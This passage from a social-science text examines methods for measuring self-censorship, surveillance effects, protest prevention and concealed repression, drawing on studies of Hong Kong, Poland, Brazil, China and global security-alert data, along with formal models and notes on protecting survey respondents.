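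A study of this kind has to estimate how many people would have read the articles otherwise. Suppose monthly views of a group of articles rise by 1,000 a month for a year, reach 100,000 in May, and then fall to 80,000 in June. At that rate, June would have had 101,000 views, so the estimated loss is 21,000. However, some of the articles might have had unusually high traffic in the spring. The Boston Marathon bombing that April, for example, would have sent many people to articles about terrorism, and a later decline could mean only that they had lost interest. Comparing the articles with others that relate to the same news, but that nobody would be nervous about reading, helps to separate self-censorship from lost interest.

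Penney later surveyed people about what would deter them. Daymude and colleagues report that a personal legal threat, or certainty that the government was watching, led to more self-censorship than a law regulating speech. This finding fits the logic of low-intensity correction, in which an official contacts people individually.

Hong Kong's national security law took effect on 30 June 2020, the day China's parliament enacted it. It banned secession and subversion in broad and ambiguous terms, and police arrested at least 100 people under it over the next six months. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (Wang and Mayer, 2022) checked in 2021 and 2022 whether archived tweets from 2019, and the accounts that posted them, were still public. It did the same for other cities and for a random sample of users.

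| | Hong Kong | Taipei | Tokyo | New York | Random users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts made private | 8.9% | 11.1% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| Accounts deleted | 14.9% | 11.9% | 14.3% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| Tweets deleted from accounts still public | 34.1% | 33.9% | 27.9% | 28.6% | 15.0% |

Hong Kong users deleted more than twice as large a share of their tweets as random users did, but only about six percentage points more than users in Tokyo or New York, and hardly more than users in Taipei. Wang and Mayer suggest that Taiwanese users may also have been afraid, since the law claims to apply outside Hong Kong and many of them travel to China. That is plausible, but it makes Taipei a poor comparison. Wang and Mayer also have no deletion rate from before the law, and they count a tweet deleted in November 2019, at the height of the protests, the same as one deleted in July 2020.

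Another of their results is hard to reconcile with fear. About 36 per cent of Hong Kong's politically sensitive tweets had become inaccessible, compared with 56 per cent of all its tweets. If those figures are comparable, users were removing political tweets at a lower rate than other tweets.

Wang and Mayer's second analysis is more convincing because it follows people over time. They collected the tweets of 1,500 Hong Kong users from January 2019 to mid-2022 and counted those with keywords that Chinese chat apps censor. The share of sensitive tweets was rising until the law took effect, then fell steadily and did not recover. The share about subjects such as travel, food and art stayed about the same.

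The main rival explanation, which Wang and Mayer acknowledge, is that the mass protests of 2019 had made everyone talk about politics, and people would have stopped anyway. The timing counts somewhat against this, because the protests had subsided by the end of 2019, while sensitive tweets rose again in the summer of 2020 and dropped soon after the law. Emigration could also explain the drop, since politically active people who left and changed their profile location would not be in the sample. Anyone who switched to code words would also be counted as silent.

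Missing tweets could bias the result in the other direction. Wang and Mayer downloaded the data in August 2022, so it leaves out tweets deleted by then. If users mostly deleted political tweets from before the law, the true decline was larger than the measured one. A project that saves posts every day would avoid this problem and show when each deletion happened. Another team found that deletions surged and sensitive tweets declined after the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, which makes it more likely that the decline in Hong Kong was at least partly due to fear.

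### When surveillance provokes resistance

The archives of communist secret police forces record where their officers worked, so researchers can compare places with more and less surveillance decades later. Economists studying East Germany found that spying reduced people's trust in one another. In Poland, more surveillance led to more protest, even though distrust should make protest harder to organise.

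The Polish evidence comes from the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south. Researchers digitised records of secret police officers posted there between 1945 and 1989 and compared them with strikes by Solidarity, the independent trade union, from 1980 to 1986. Each additional officer in a municipality was associated with an increase of 0.09 standard deviations in protests and a decrease of 0.07 standard deviations in sabotage. The researchers measured sabotage by how many people missed "voluntary" Saturday work.

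The police may have sent more officers to places where they expected trouble, so the researchers used the Catholic Church as a source of near-random variation in surveillance. In some municipalities the secret police recruited the local priest, who spied on parishioners and found other informants, and in others they failed. The Church decided where priests went, often because another priest had retired, so a town's politics should have had little to do with whether it got a corruptible one. Surveillance that resulted from a recruited priest also increased protests and reduced sabotage. This finding assumes that a recruited priest affected protest only through surveillance. That might be wrong if parishioners who found out were angry at the betrayal itself.

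Dissidents' accounts suggest two reasons why surveillance increased protest. Many were angry about being watched. Some also felt they had to prove that they were not informers, and public protest was a convincing way to do it. One man whom others suspected of informing went on a public hunger strike. Sabotage may have fallen because Solidarity wanted its members to act lawfully and give the government no excuse for violence.

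Digital surveillance may provoke less anger than human informers do. Xu (2023) ran an experiment with college students in two regions of China, varying what they read about how surveillance operated. Digital surveillance damaged the students' trust in one another and the regime's legitimacy less than human surveillance did, but both kinds deterred political participation. Xu attributes the difference to the absence of a person intruding on private life. If this holds outside the experiment, a government that replaces informers with cameras keeps the deterrent and avoids some of the backlash. However, reading about surveillance is very different from living under it, as the Polish miners did, and anger may take years to build.

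### A model of dissent under near-perfect surveillance

Daymude and colleagues built a mathematical model of when people censor themselves. Each person has a level of dissent she would like to express, from 0 to 1, and a level of boldness, which is how much she values expressing it compared with avoiding punishment. The authority has a tolerance, below which it punishes nothing, a severity of punishment, and a level of surveillance from 0 to 1. It is also more likely to notice louder dissent:

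chance of being noticed = surveillance + (1 − surveillance) × dissent expressed

People whose desired dissent is below the authority's tolerance comply without giving anything up. Of the rest, some defy it and say what they want, while others censor themselves. How many do each depends on the form of punishment.

A uniform punishment is equally severe for everyone the authority catches. Suppose the authority tolerates dissent up to 0.2, the severity is 1, and a woman with a boldness of 2 wants to express dissent of 0.6. Expressing all of it instead of stopping at 0.2 is worth 2 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.8, to her. If surveillance is 0.2, her chance of being noticed is 0.68, so the expected punishment is 0.68. This is less than 0.8, so she speaks her mind. If surveillance is perfect, she would certainly receive a punishment of 1, so she says only what the authority tolerates.

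With a proportional punishment, people are punished more the more dissent they express. The table applies the model's formula to two people who both want to express dissent of 0.9, with a tolerance of 0.2 and a severity of 2.

| Surveillance | Dissent expressed by a cautious critic (boldness 1.5) | Dissent expressed by a bold critic (boldness 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
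| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

As surveillance improves, the bold critic becomes more outspoken, while the cautious critic retreats to the tolerated level well before surveillance is perfect. Toning down her message makes the bold critic less likely to be noticed when surveillance is weak, but she gains less from it when the authority sees everything. Under perfect surveillance, anyone whose boldness at least equals the severity of punishment says everything she wants to, and everyone else says only what is allowed, whatever they want to say. Researchers could look for moderate criticism disappearing while a few people remain as outspoken as ever.

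An authority can always silence the few remaining dissenters by threatening a harsher punishment. In the model, zero tolerance, perfect surveillance and a severe enough threat eliminate all dissent, and the authority never has to punish anyone.

Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that starts out moderate and changes its policy in small random steps, keeping the changes that leave it better off. In one run with 100,000 people, it first relaxed until it tolerated everything, then became stricter while increasing surveillance and severity. Punishments rose briefly, then fell as more people censored themselves. When people were bold enough on average and moderately discontented, the authority almost never reached suppression, because punishing so many people early on was too great a burden.

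The model is a useful guide to what to look for, but it omits some factors that the evidence suggests matter. It assumes that people's desires and boldness stay fixed, so it cannot show surveillance making people angry, as it did in Upper Silesia. It also assumes that the authority never punishes an innocent person by mistake, although false alarms would give people less reason to stay within the rules. Finally, it assumes that each person decides alone, although people often find courage when they see others speaking.

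### When control arrives slowly

Before-and-after studies need a date when repression changed, so they can miss self-censorship that grows gradually. For example, a government might add cameras, warnings and rules a little at a time, and political posts might fall by 2 per cent a month. If ordinary news makes the monthly total fluctuate by 5 per cent, no single month will look unusual. After three years, people would be writing 52 per cent fewer political posts, but a study of any one new rule would probably have found no effect.

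Karpa discusses a theory that each reminder of surveillance makes people a little more cautious and that they do not fully recover. The Kazakh results are consistent with this theory, since a reminder of surveillance made people quieter and a promise of privacy did not make them more open. But the experiment took place on a single occasion, so it cannot show what happens over years.

Comparing early and late adopters of the same system, as in the study of China's Golden Shield Project, works even if the effect builds gradually, as long as the late adopters do not already censor themselves in anticipation. Researchers can also start a panel before anything dramatic has happened and ask the same people the same questions every year. This is expensive and may take a decade to produce results, but researchers cannot collect the early answers retroactively.

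Self-censorship is even harder to measure when people stop noticing that they adjust what they say. If asked whether they censor themselves, they will honestly say no. A list experiment does not solve this, because it protects people who know they are hiding something. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, write that governments conceal much of their digital control and that propaganda makes it seem normal. Approval of surveillance is also not a reliable sign that people speak freely, since accepting surveillance may be a way to cope with it. Karpa cites a survey in which 61 per cent of Chinese respondents said that the government should have the right to monitor people's emails and other online messages, compared with 32 per cent in Kazakhstan, although self-censorship appears to be more common in China.

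Questions about behaviour may reveal more than questions about fear. A researcher could ask a respondent when she last discussed a politician with a colleague, or show her two versions of a message and ask which she would send to a family group chat and which she would say aloud at dinner. If she consistently chooses the milder version for the chat, she is adjusting what she says, even if she has never thought of it as censorship. Some of the difference may be politeness, so the test should include embarrassing but non-political subjects for comparison.

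Emigrants can provide another comparison, because people sometimes recognise that they censored themselves only after they no longer need to. Researchers could follow their posts from before they left until a year or two afterwards. The results would not give a national average, because people who emigrate tend to be more critical than those who stay. Emigrants with relatives at home may also remain just as careful abroad.

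None of these methods can detect when steering has kept a person from forming an opinion. That person has no opinion to withhold, so a measure of self-censorship will correctly record zero.

### Keeping respondents safe

Honest survey answers can be used as evidence against the respondent. In Kazakhstan, the survey company paid Karpa's respondents about $1.50 each by phone number, and every legal SIM card there is linked to an identity document. Although an ethics committee at the country's Nazarbayev University approved the study, anyone who obtained both the payment records and the answers could have matched names to opinions about protest.

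Researchers should store respondents' payment details separately from their answers and destroy whatever connects them as soon as payments are complete. Encrypted storage outside the country protects the data from a police raid on a local office, but officials can still question the interviewers. Even without names, a dataset can identify people. In a town of 5,000 adults, two sexes, six age groups, four levels of education and ten occupations give 480 combinations, or about ten people each on average, and some combinations will describe only one person. A published dataset should use broader categories or leave some of these details out.

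Under a repressive government, spoken consent is often safer than a signed form, which is good practice in most countries but proves that somebody took part. Participants need to know who is paying for the research, what could happen if their answers leaked, and that they can skip any question without losing their payment. Researchers should not promise complete confidentiality if the phone network or survey platform could be under surveillance.

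Measuring self-censorship can itself expose people. A list experiment hides individual views, but researchers must also compare its results with answers to a direct question, and anyone who answers that question honestly loses the protection of the list. Asking a separate sample the direct question still exposes the people in that sample. It may be better to take the direct answers from an existing poll, as long as it asked the question in the same way at about the same time.

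Studies of deleted posts raise a similar problem, even though nobody is interviewed. The archives that Wang and Mayer used contain tweets that people may have removed because they feared arrest, and those people never agreed to take part in research. Publishing only totals protects them better than quoting examples, since readers can often use a search engine or another archive to trace a distinctive sentence to the person who wrote it.

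Researchers should not ask at all if an honest answer is a crime and they cannot keep the answers from the police. Consent does not make that risk acceptable. They also should not ask if the study is too small to provide much information. A list experiment with 400 people has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so it would put all 400 at risk without being able to reliably detect even the 20-point gap in the first example.

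## Estimating how much protest a government prevents

Researchers can study prevention without interviewing anybody. If a government blocks every protest it sees coming, the only protests that happen are the ones it failed to foresee. Andirin and colleagues used this idea to build a monthly index of preventiveness, meaning how willing a government is to block protests. They measured willingness instead of counting blocked protests because activists who are sure the police will stop them give up organising.

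### When a government steps in

In the model, people sometimes have a grievance, and an opposition decides whether to organise a protest about it. The opposition can announce the protest, which is easy but informs the government, or plan it in secret, which takes more effort. The government then estimates the probability of a protest from what it knows. It can block the protest by closing a square, cutting off the internet or sending police to likely meeting points.

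Blocking disrupts business and ties up police officers, but a protest might grow into a revolution or force the government into a crackdown. Suppose that a protest has a 1 per cent chance of bringing down the government, which its leaders would regard as a loss of $400 million, and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a crackdown that costs them $2 million:

loss from a protest = 0.01 × 400 + 0.5 × 2 = $5 million

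If closing the square costs $2 million, it is worth doing when the probability of a protest is above 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. In general:

cutoff = cost of blocking ÷ loss from a protest, up to a maximum of 1

preventiveness = 1 − cutoff

This government's preventiveness is 0.6. If closing the square cost $6 million, even a protest that was certain to happen would not be worth blocking, so the cutoff would be 1 and preventiveness would be zero.

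When organisers announce a protest, the government knows it is coming, so any government with a cutoff below 1 would block it. Oppositions in the model understand this and announce protests only where the government will allow them. One announced protest that takes place is therefore enough to estimate a government's preventiveness at zero.

### Two countries with the same number of protests

Researchers seldom know what a protest would cost a government, so they have to infer the cutoff from forecasts. If protests go ahead when the forecast probability is 0.7, the cutoff must be at least 0.7, and preventiveness can be at most 0.3. The highest forecast in the data therefore gives an upper bound:

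preventiveness ≤ 1 − highest forecast

Two invented countries both have protests on half of all days:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in 100 days | 50 | 50 |
| Daily forecasts | 0.5 every day | 1 on 50 days, 0 on the other 50 |
| Highest forecast | 0.5 | 1 |
| Preventiveness | Between 0 and 0.5 | 0 |

Countries A and B each had 50 protests. Country B's protests were predictable, and its government allowed all of them. Country A's government might block every protest whose predicted probability is above 0.5, or it might block none because organisers there decide at the last minute and nobody can predict their protests. The number of protests is therefore not enough to tell which government is more tolerant.

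The bound also depends on how good the forecasts are. A researcher who knew only that country B had protests on half of all days would forecast 0.5 every day and conclude that preventiveness could be as high as 0.5. Poor information makes the bound too loose, so tolerant governments look as though they might be preventive.

Random errors in the forecasts have the opposite effect. If the true probability is 0.3 on each of 30 days and forecasts are typically off by 0.1, the highest of the 30 will be about 0.5. The bound will then be 0.5 when it should be 0.7. One of Andirin and colleagues' solutions is to fit the forecasting model to data from other months, then check whether a protest occurred on the day with the highest forecast.

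### Security alerts and the monthly index

The method requires data on which protests people expected, and ordinary protest datasets do not include this. Andirin and colleagues got it from security alerts issued from 2010 to 2019 for 150 countries by Crisis24, a company that warns travellers and businesses about strikes, storms, crime and unrest. On 6 July 2018, for example, Crisis24 warned of a march in Arequipa, Peru, on 10 July over the price of public transport.

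A program searched the alerts for protests and their dates. It counted a protest as anticipated if an alert had mentioned it at least a day earlier, and about half of all protests met that test. The main index scores a country 0 in a month with at least one anticipated protest and 1 in a month with none. Andirin and colleagues also built forecasts that added internet searches, news reports and tweets about protests, but the results were almost the same.

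A score of 1 means only that preventiveness could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The average country had an anticipated protest in 32 per cent of months, so it scored 1 in the other 68 per cent. A reader who took the index as a direct estimate would conclude that the average government prevents nearly all protest about two-thirds of the time.

The program can also make a government that prevents protests look tolerant, because it treats a date in an alert as the date of a protest even if no later alert confirms that anyone turned up. If police had sealed off the centre of Arequipa on 10 July, Peru would still have scored 0 for the month. An alert about Zimbabwe's "million citizen march" of 2011, at which nobody marched, would have had the same effect.

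To check how thorough the alerts are, Andirin and colleagues compared them with an international record of natural disasters, which is less vulnerable to biased reporting. Crisis24 flagged a disaster in over 89 per cent of the country-months that had a severe one. The most similar open source, a database of US government travel warnings, managed 38 per cent. But governments have more reason to hide a protest than an earthquake, and Crisis24 did much worse against protest records that academic experts had compiled:

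| Place and period | Protests in the experts' data | Share in Crisis24 |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran, two waves in 2017–2019 | 12 | 50% |
| Iran's nine next-largest cities, same waves | 66 | 24% |
| Rest of Iran, same waves | 382 | 4% |
| Russia outside Moscow and St Petersburg, one week in 2011 | 84 | 4% |
| China, 2010–2012 | 621 | 2% |
| Chile, 2010–2019 | 31,754 | 1% |

Low coverage matters a great deal in a country with few protests, but less than these figures suggest in a country with many, because a single anticipated protest is enough to set the month's score to 0. If a government allows ten announced protests each month and Crisis24 has a 5 per cent chance of picking up each one, Crisis24 would miss all ten in about 60 per cent of months (0.95^10). In those months, a government that blocked nothing would score 1. If the chance of picking up each protest were 24 per cent, this would happen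 in only about 6 per cent of months.

### Checks against emergencies and expert ratings

The index should rise when a government bans gatherings. Bahrain declared martial law in March 2011, a month after mass protests began, and lifted it in June. The index rose for roughly those months, although protests and clashes continued all year. In Mali, a state of emergency banned gatherings of more than 50 people from January to July 2013. The index was at 1 throughout, then fell in some of the following months. Thailand formally ended martial law in April 2015 but kept similar restrictions, and its index still reached 1 in some months.

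Andirin and colleagues combined seven such episodes and measured how the index changed over the first six months. It rose by 0.15 on average when they used the official dates of each emergency. That rise could be chance, because increases of up to 0.17 were fairly common when they moved the episodes to random countries and months 500 times. When they used the dates on which repression seemed to tighten or ease, the rise was 0.37, which is very unlikely to be chance.

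The stronger result depends on judgement, because the researchers took those dates from written accounts. In Egypt, for example, they counted repression as easing when Hosni Mubarak resigned in February 2011, although the official emergency continued until 2012. That is a sensible reading, but someone else might have chosen different dates. The researchers also selected episodes with clear evidence of prevention, so the test shows more about whether the index responds to open bans than about whether it would detect a quieter campaign of warnings.

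An earlier version of the study, *Real-time Surveillance of Repression* (Andırın, Neggers and colleagues, 2022), compared the index with expert ratings of the freedom to protest. Countries with worse ratings tended to have higher preventiveness. A placebo index built the same way from weather alerts was not strongly related to the ratings, so differences in how well Crisis24 covers each country probably do not explain the result. Preventiveness also tended to change before the ratings did, though large changes in the ratings were rare.

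In the same version, preventiveness rose sharply during the first Covid lockdowns and was back to normal by the end of 2020. Some governments probably used the virus as an excuse to stop protests. But many people would have stayed at home anyway for fear of infection, and the index does not show how much of the rise was due to each.

The index can also fall when a government tolerates only the protests that suit it. Under Thailand's martial law, the index dropped in months when rubber farmers held planned protests. The military government may have worried much less about rubber prices than about its political opponents, and so used a different cutoff for each. A monthly score of 0 applies the more tolerant cutoff to everyone. Andırın and colleagues report that preventiveness fell by about 21 percentage points in election months in countries that were not democracies, compared with about 6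 points in democracies.

*The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) models why rulers with reliable security forces sometimes permit protests that they could prevent. A score of 0 therefore does not show that a government was unable to stop protests, or that it would allow the next one.

Andirin and colleagues tested whether the type of protest mattered by leaving out pro-government rallies, then strikes, then small protests. The index hardly changed, so obviously harmless events are unlikely to drive the results. However, a large protest about rubber prices would have stayed in the data after all three exclusions.

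### Export prices and prevention

Because the index is monthly, researchers can use it to study what makes governments more preventive. Andirin and colleagues looked at world prices for the commodities that 90 countries export. Most countries are too small to influence those prices, so price changes are nearly independent of what the government does.

A rise of about 10 per cent in a country's export prices increased preventiveness by about 4.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.4 to 7.7. That is about one more month in every 22 without an anticipated protest. The result held without the largest exporters, whose own politics might affect world prices.

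Andirin and colleagues think extra revenue gives a government more to lose and more money to spend on keeping control. Higher prices may instead have made people richer and less inclined to protest. The timing makes this less likely, since government revenue rose immediately, while the wider economy hardly responded until the following year. But a government can spend oil money on food subsidies or public-sector wages within months, and citizens who benefit may lose interest in protesting before the growth figures change.

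They also repeated the analysis on annual data, controlling for whether protests occurred. The effect of the extra revenue shrank by about a quarter but remained clear. The control helps but is imperfect, because successful prevention would itself reduce protests.

The study found no similar effect on suppression, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on prevention.

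### A contented country and a silent one

Two hypothetical countries have had no protests for ten years. In the first, people have no serious grievances and the government would allow any protest, so its true preventiveness is zero. In the second, police used to arrest organisers before every march, people gave up organising ten years ago, and true preventiveness is 0.9.

| | Contented country | Silent country |
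|---|---|---|
| Protests in ten years | 0 | 0 |
| Anticipated protests | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly index | Always 1 | Always 1 |
| True preventiveness | 0 | 0.9 |

The upper bound is correct for both countries but useless, since preventiveness can never be above 1 anyway. Turning the bound into an estimate requires an assumption about grievances. The 2022 version assumes that a protest would sometimes be almost certain if the government did nothing to prevent it. If so, ten years without a predictable protest would be strong evidence of prevention. The assumption is reasonable for the second country but false for the first, and a researcher cannot tell from the protest data which country they are looking at.

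The index would also lag if the second country's government changed its mind. In the model, the opposition understands how the government will behave, but in practice the score would stay at 1 until somebody risked announcing a march.

Andirin and colleagues acknowledge that the index is mechanically linked to the amount of protest, since a month with no protests cannot have an anticipated one. The average country had no recorded protest in about 51 per cent of months and only unanticipated protests in another 17 per cent. About three-quarters of all scores of 1 therefore come from months in which Crisis24 recorded no protest.

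They answer that the index still provides information when protests occur. In Bahrain it rose during martial law although people kept protesting. In months with at least one protest, alerts about protests mentioned human rights concerns more often when preventiveness was high. The share was about 1.4 per cent in months with neither prevention nor suppression, and preventiveness added about 1.2 percentage points. Human Rights Watch's news alerts also mentioned human rights concerns and preventive tactics about a third more often. The result on export prices held when they excluded the countries with the fewest protests.

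These checks make it hard to dismiss the index as an inverted count of protests. They do not help with the contented country, which has no months with protests and so would not appear in the comparisons of human rights concerns. The index is most useful for tracking when protests became harder to foresee in a country that has them regularly, and least useful for ranking countries without protests.

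### Rainfall and the dissident calendar

Other researchers have tried to separate governments' actions from protesters' by using events that neither side controls. *AI-tocracy* used the weather to study police purchases in China, and Emily Hencken Ritter and Courtenay Conrad had earlier used rainfall to study how governments respond to dissent. They did so because each side acts on what it expects from the other. If activists stay at home when they expect a crackdown, a simple comparison will make dissent look less dangerous than it is.

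Comparing dry and rainy days avoids this problem, as in the Chinese study. Suppose police arrest protesters on 30 of 100 dry days and 20 of 100 rainy days, and that protests take place on 50 of the dry days and 30 of the rainy ones. Dry weather adds 20 protests and 10 days with arrests, so each additional protest adds half a day with arrests on average. This assumes that rain affects arrests only by reducing protests. If rain also makes officers less willing to make arrests, the estimate will be too high.

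*Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (Ritter and Conrad, 2016) argues that the effect of dissent on repression should depend on how much dissent the government prevents. Where a government prevents most dissent, the protests that still happen are unusual, and it is unclear how the government will respond to them. According to Andirin and colleagues' summary of the African data, repression increased after dissent, and the size of the increase depended on how democratic the country was, a proxy for prevention.

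The rainfall method therefore measures suppression and uses prevention to explain why suppression varies, but it does not estimate how many protests a government prevented. Its results also apply mainly to protests that a shower could stop, and police may react differently to a group determined enough to march in a storm.

Rory Truex looked for preventive acts directly, using dates known in advance. An anniversary can bring activists out on the same day without anyone organising them, but the police can also prepare for it. In *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression* (Truex, 2019), he studied detentions of dissidents in China from 1998 to 2014. Sensitive dates and events seemed to account for more than 20 per cent of them. These detentions also tended to be shorter and to rely less on formal criminal procedure, as we would expect if the police only wanted people out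 of the way until the date had passed. Tibet had its own calendar of sensitive dates.

Suppose police in a city detain two dissidents in an ordinary week and ten in the week before an anniversary. The extra eight are probably due to the date. If there are three such weeks a year, the police make 30 detentions in those weeks and 98 in the other 49. The 24 extra detentions are about 19 per cent of the year's total of 128.

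Unlike the index, the calendar method can find prevention even if no protest follows. It also avoids much of the problem with contentment, since police have little reason to detain people before an anniversary that nobody would mark. But it captures only prevention that varies with the calendar. If the police in the example detained ten dissidents every week, they would be far more repressive, but the method would attribute none of the detentions to the anniversary.

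The records are also incomplete. McConnell Center's *Dr Who China and Unknown Soldiers* (2016), an account of a talk by Truex, reports that he used the US congressional commission's prisoner database, as Xu did, and that China's secrecy limited what he could find. Short, informal detentions are the easiest to miss, so the true share linked to sensitive dates could be well above 20 per cent. At the end of 2025, the human rights organisation Dui Hua stopped updating its *Political Prisoner Database*, which covers people imprisoned in China since 1980, so extending the work will be harder.

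### When the government's forecasts are better

Andirin and colleagues' bound is tightest when researchers know as much as the government does. But governments can read private messages and recruit informers, while researchers have public sources such as the Crisis24 alerts. AI may widen this gap by helping governments search data that only they have.

Suppose two governments face the same 100 days. On 20 of them, activists have secretly planned a protest that has a 90 per cent chance of happening. On the other 80, the chance of a protest is 5 per cent. Both governments can tell which days have a planned protest, but only the second blocks those protests.

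| | Tolerant government | Preventive government |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| True preventiveness | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected protests | 22 | 4 |
| Upper bound, using the government's forecasts | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Upper bound, if the researcher cannot tell the days apart | 0.78 | 0.96 |

A researcher who cannot tell the days apart can forecast only the average, which is 0.22 in the first country and 0.04 in the second. The bounds are still valid, but they are now similar for the two countries, even though one government tolerates almost everything and the other almost nothing.

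The gap can also create a false trend. If activists move from public Facebook pages to encrypted chats, Crisis24 will anticipate fewer protests and the index will rise, even if the government is as tolerant as before. Researchers could check whether unanticipated protests have increased by about as much as anticipated ones have fallen. If the total has also fallen, the switch to private messages cannot fully explain the drop in anticipated protests.

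Better forecasts can also let a government prevent more protests even if it is no more willing to intervene. For example, a government with a cutoff of 0.4 might be able to forecast only a 30 per cent chance of protest on each of 100 days. It never steps in, and about 30 protests take place. It then buys software that identifies exactly which 30 days will have protests. The forecast for those days rises to 1, so the government steps in and prevents all 30 protests. Its preventiveness stays at 0.6 throughout. A study of what AI adds to repression therefore needs to estimate the government's forecasting ability as well as its cutoff, and the alert data do not measure that ability.

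No government's forecasts are perfect. Journal of Democracy's *After a Wave of Protests, China’s Silent Crackdown* describes China's protests against Covid controls as a series of local failures of prevention that seem to have overwhelmed the censors for a time. The model predicts that this kind of protest will still occur under a very preventive government. If nobody had announced any of these protests in advance, the index would have stayed at 1.

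## Estimating concealed repression and deterrence from public opinion

The index that Andirin and colleagues built from the predictability of protests does not cover beatings in police cells or other repression that the state keeps secret. Titova and colleagues try to estimate both concealed repression and deterrence from how often a government openly represses activists and what the public thinks of those activists, both of which researchers can observe. The calculation takes one line, but it depends on a model of how governments, activists and the public respond to each other.

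### Concede, repress openly or repress secretly

In the model, activists first decide whether to organise. Their success might help or harm the public. Titova and colleagues give Solidarity in Poland as an example of helpful activists and the Mojahedin in Iran as an example of harmful ones. The government knows which kind it faces. It can concede to their demands, repress them openly, or repress them secretly, which takes extra effort. People then decide whether to protest, and a protest succeeds only if activists have organised and the government has not conceded.

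When people see open repression, they learn that there are activists to join, but they also come to think somewhat worse of those activists. In the model, the government finds it less painful to concede to helpful activists than to harmful ones, so it sometimes concedes to the helpful ones, and the activists it openly represses are more often harmful. But it cannot spare every helpful activist. If it did, the public would conclude that anyone openly repressed must be harmful, nobody would protest, and the government could safely start repressing helpful activists too. The government therefore openly represses all the harmful activists and some of the helpful ones.

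Secrecy works differently, by leaving people unsure whether there is a movement to join. Suppose activists organise on 50 of 100 days and the government secretly represses them on 25 of those. The public sees no activism on 75 days, and activists organised on only 25, or a third, of them. Many people who would have joined a real movement will therefore stay at home. So when repression is easy enough to hide, the government represses everyone who organises, whether helpful or harmful, and concedes to nobody.

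This is why observed repression can fall while total repression rises. In the next example, activists organise 100 times, 40 of these efforts are helpful, and a government that hides nothing concedes to a quarter of the helpful ones.

| Cases in which hiding is easy enough | Open repression | Secret repression | Concessions | Total repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Half | 45 | 50 | 5 | 95 |
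| Nine in ten | 9 | 90 | 1 | 99 |

A monitor who counted only open repression would report a fall of 90 per cent. Total repression rises because concealed repression replaces concessions as well as open repression. The table assumes that activists organise equally often in every row, although they have less reason to organise once concessions stop. In simulations of the full model, which allow for this, Titova and colleagues still found that open repression fell as total repression rose.

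The broad definition of concealment includes covert surveillance, charging activists with non-political crimes, and flooding social media to drown out the news. Software that makes any of these easier would move a government down the table.

### Brazil's killings and its banned books

Researchers can seldom check such a prediction, because they would need to know what the government hid. Brazil is an exception because a truth commission later documented killings that the military regime had concealed by burying bodies in secret graves or throwing them into the sea. Titova and colleagues measured concealed repression by the number of political killings each year from 1964 to 1979, and revealed repression by the share of submitted books that censors banned, taken from Reimão's *Proíbo a publicação e circulação* (2014). The regime hardly hid its censorship, and newspapers sometimes printed poems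 or recipes in place of censored articles.

The correlation between the share of books banned and the number of people the regime killed was -0.45, so censors tended to ban a larger share in years when the regime killed fewer people. We would expect this if one form of repression replaced the other, but the correlation is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

The book data are weaker than that figure suggests. *Repressão e resistência* (Reimão, 2011) gives a yearly table that starts in 1970, when the government introduced prior censorship of books, so any ratio for the first six years has to come from another source or an assumption. With only ten years of data, a correlation of this size would arise by chance about one time in five. Some ratios also depend on very few books. Censors banned 5 of 25 in 1970 and 2 of 16 in 1972, compared with 109 of 132 in 1975.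 These counts cover only the files that survived, and nobody knows what share of the original files that is.

Most of the banned books had little to do with political activism. Of roughly 70 banned titles by Brazilian authors in the archive, Reimão classes about 60 as erotic or pornographic. The jump in 1975 came under President Ernesto Geisel, who had promised a gradual political opening. *Livros pornográficos e o surto censório durante o governo Geisel (1974-1979)* (Londero, 2014) discusses several explanations. Censors may have wanted to prove that they were still needed. Writers who had censored themselves in the harshest years may have become bolder, giving the censors more to ban. Geisel may have been reassuring conservatives who distrusted the opening. Any of these explanations could be true even if the government was not replacing killings with book bans.

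Titova and colleagues might have found a positive correlation if they had counted censored newspaper articles instead of books. Londero quotes the historian Carlos Fico, who says that press censorship, unlike censorship of entertainment and morals, coincided with the period of greatest repression. The Brazilian case shows that a visible measure can rise while hidden killings fall, but it is weak evidence that the regime substituted censorship for killings.

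### The index

To estimate repression that nobody can see, Titova and colleagues use the public's change of mind. Their index, R, is meant to capture how often repression either hits activists or keeps them from organising, on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = 1 − [(q − q′) ÷ (1 − q)] × P

Here q is the probability that the public assigns to activists being helpful, q′ is that probability after people have seen the government repress them, and P is the probability of observed repression. If q is 0.40, q′ is 0.34 and P is 0.30, then:

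R = 1 − (0.06 ÷ 0.60) × 0.30 = 0.97

In a count of 1,000 days, the government openly represses activists on 300. The public believes that 34 per cent of those activists are helpful, which makes 102 helpful and 198 harmful. On days when it isn't hiding repression, the government in the model never concedes to harmful activists, so these 198 are all the harmful ones it faced. Helpful activists make up 40 per cent of those who organise, so the 198 are the other 60 per cent, and there must have been 132 helpful ones. The government openly repressed 102 of them, so it must have conceded to the other 30. Those 30 days out of 1,000 are the 0.03 that the formula subtracts.

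On the remaining 670 days, the public saw neither repression nor a concession. The index counts all of these days as repression, on the grounds that either the government repressed activists secretly or the fear of repression stopped anyone from organising. It does not separate the two, so R is 0.97 whether activists organised on 500 of the 1,000 days, which implies 170 days of secret repression, or on 900, which implies 570.

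In slides from January 2026, Titova and colleagues list three ways to deal with not knowing how often activists organise. Researchers can assume that only repression ever stops activists from organising, which is the assumption behind R. They can try to estimate the frequency from other data. Or they can assume that the frequency stays constant and study only changes in total repression over time. The first option is the most convenient but requires the strongest assumption.

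### What the formula does with a free country

Suppose activists in a free country organise every day, the police leave them alone, and the government ignores them. No one is repressed or deterred, so R should be 0 by definition. But P is also 0, so the formula gives R = 1, the score of a perfectly repressive state.

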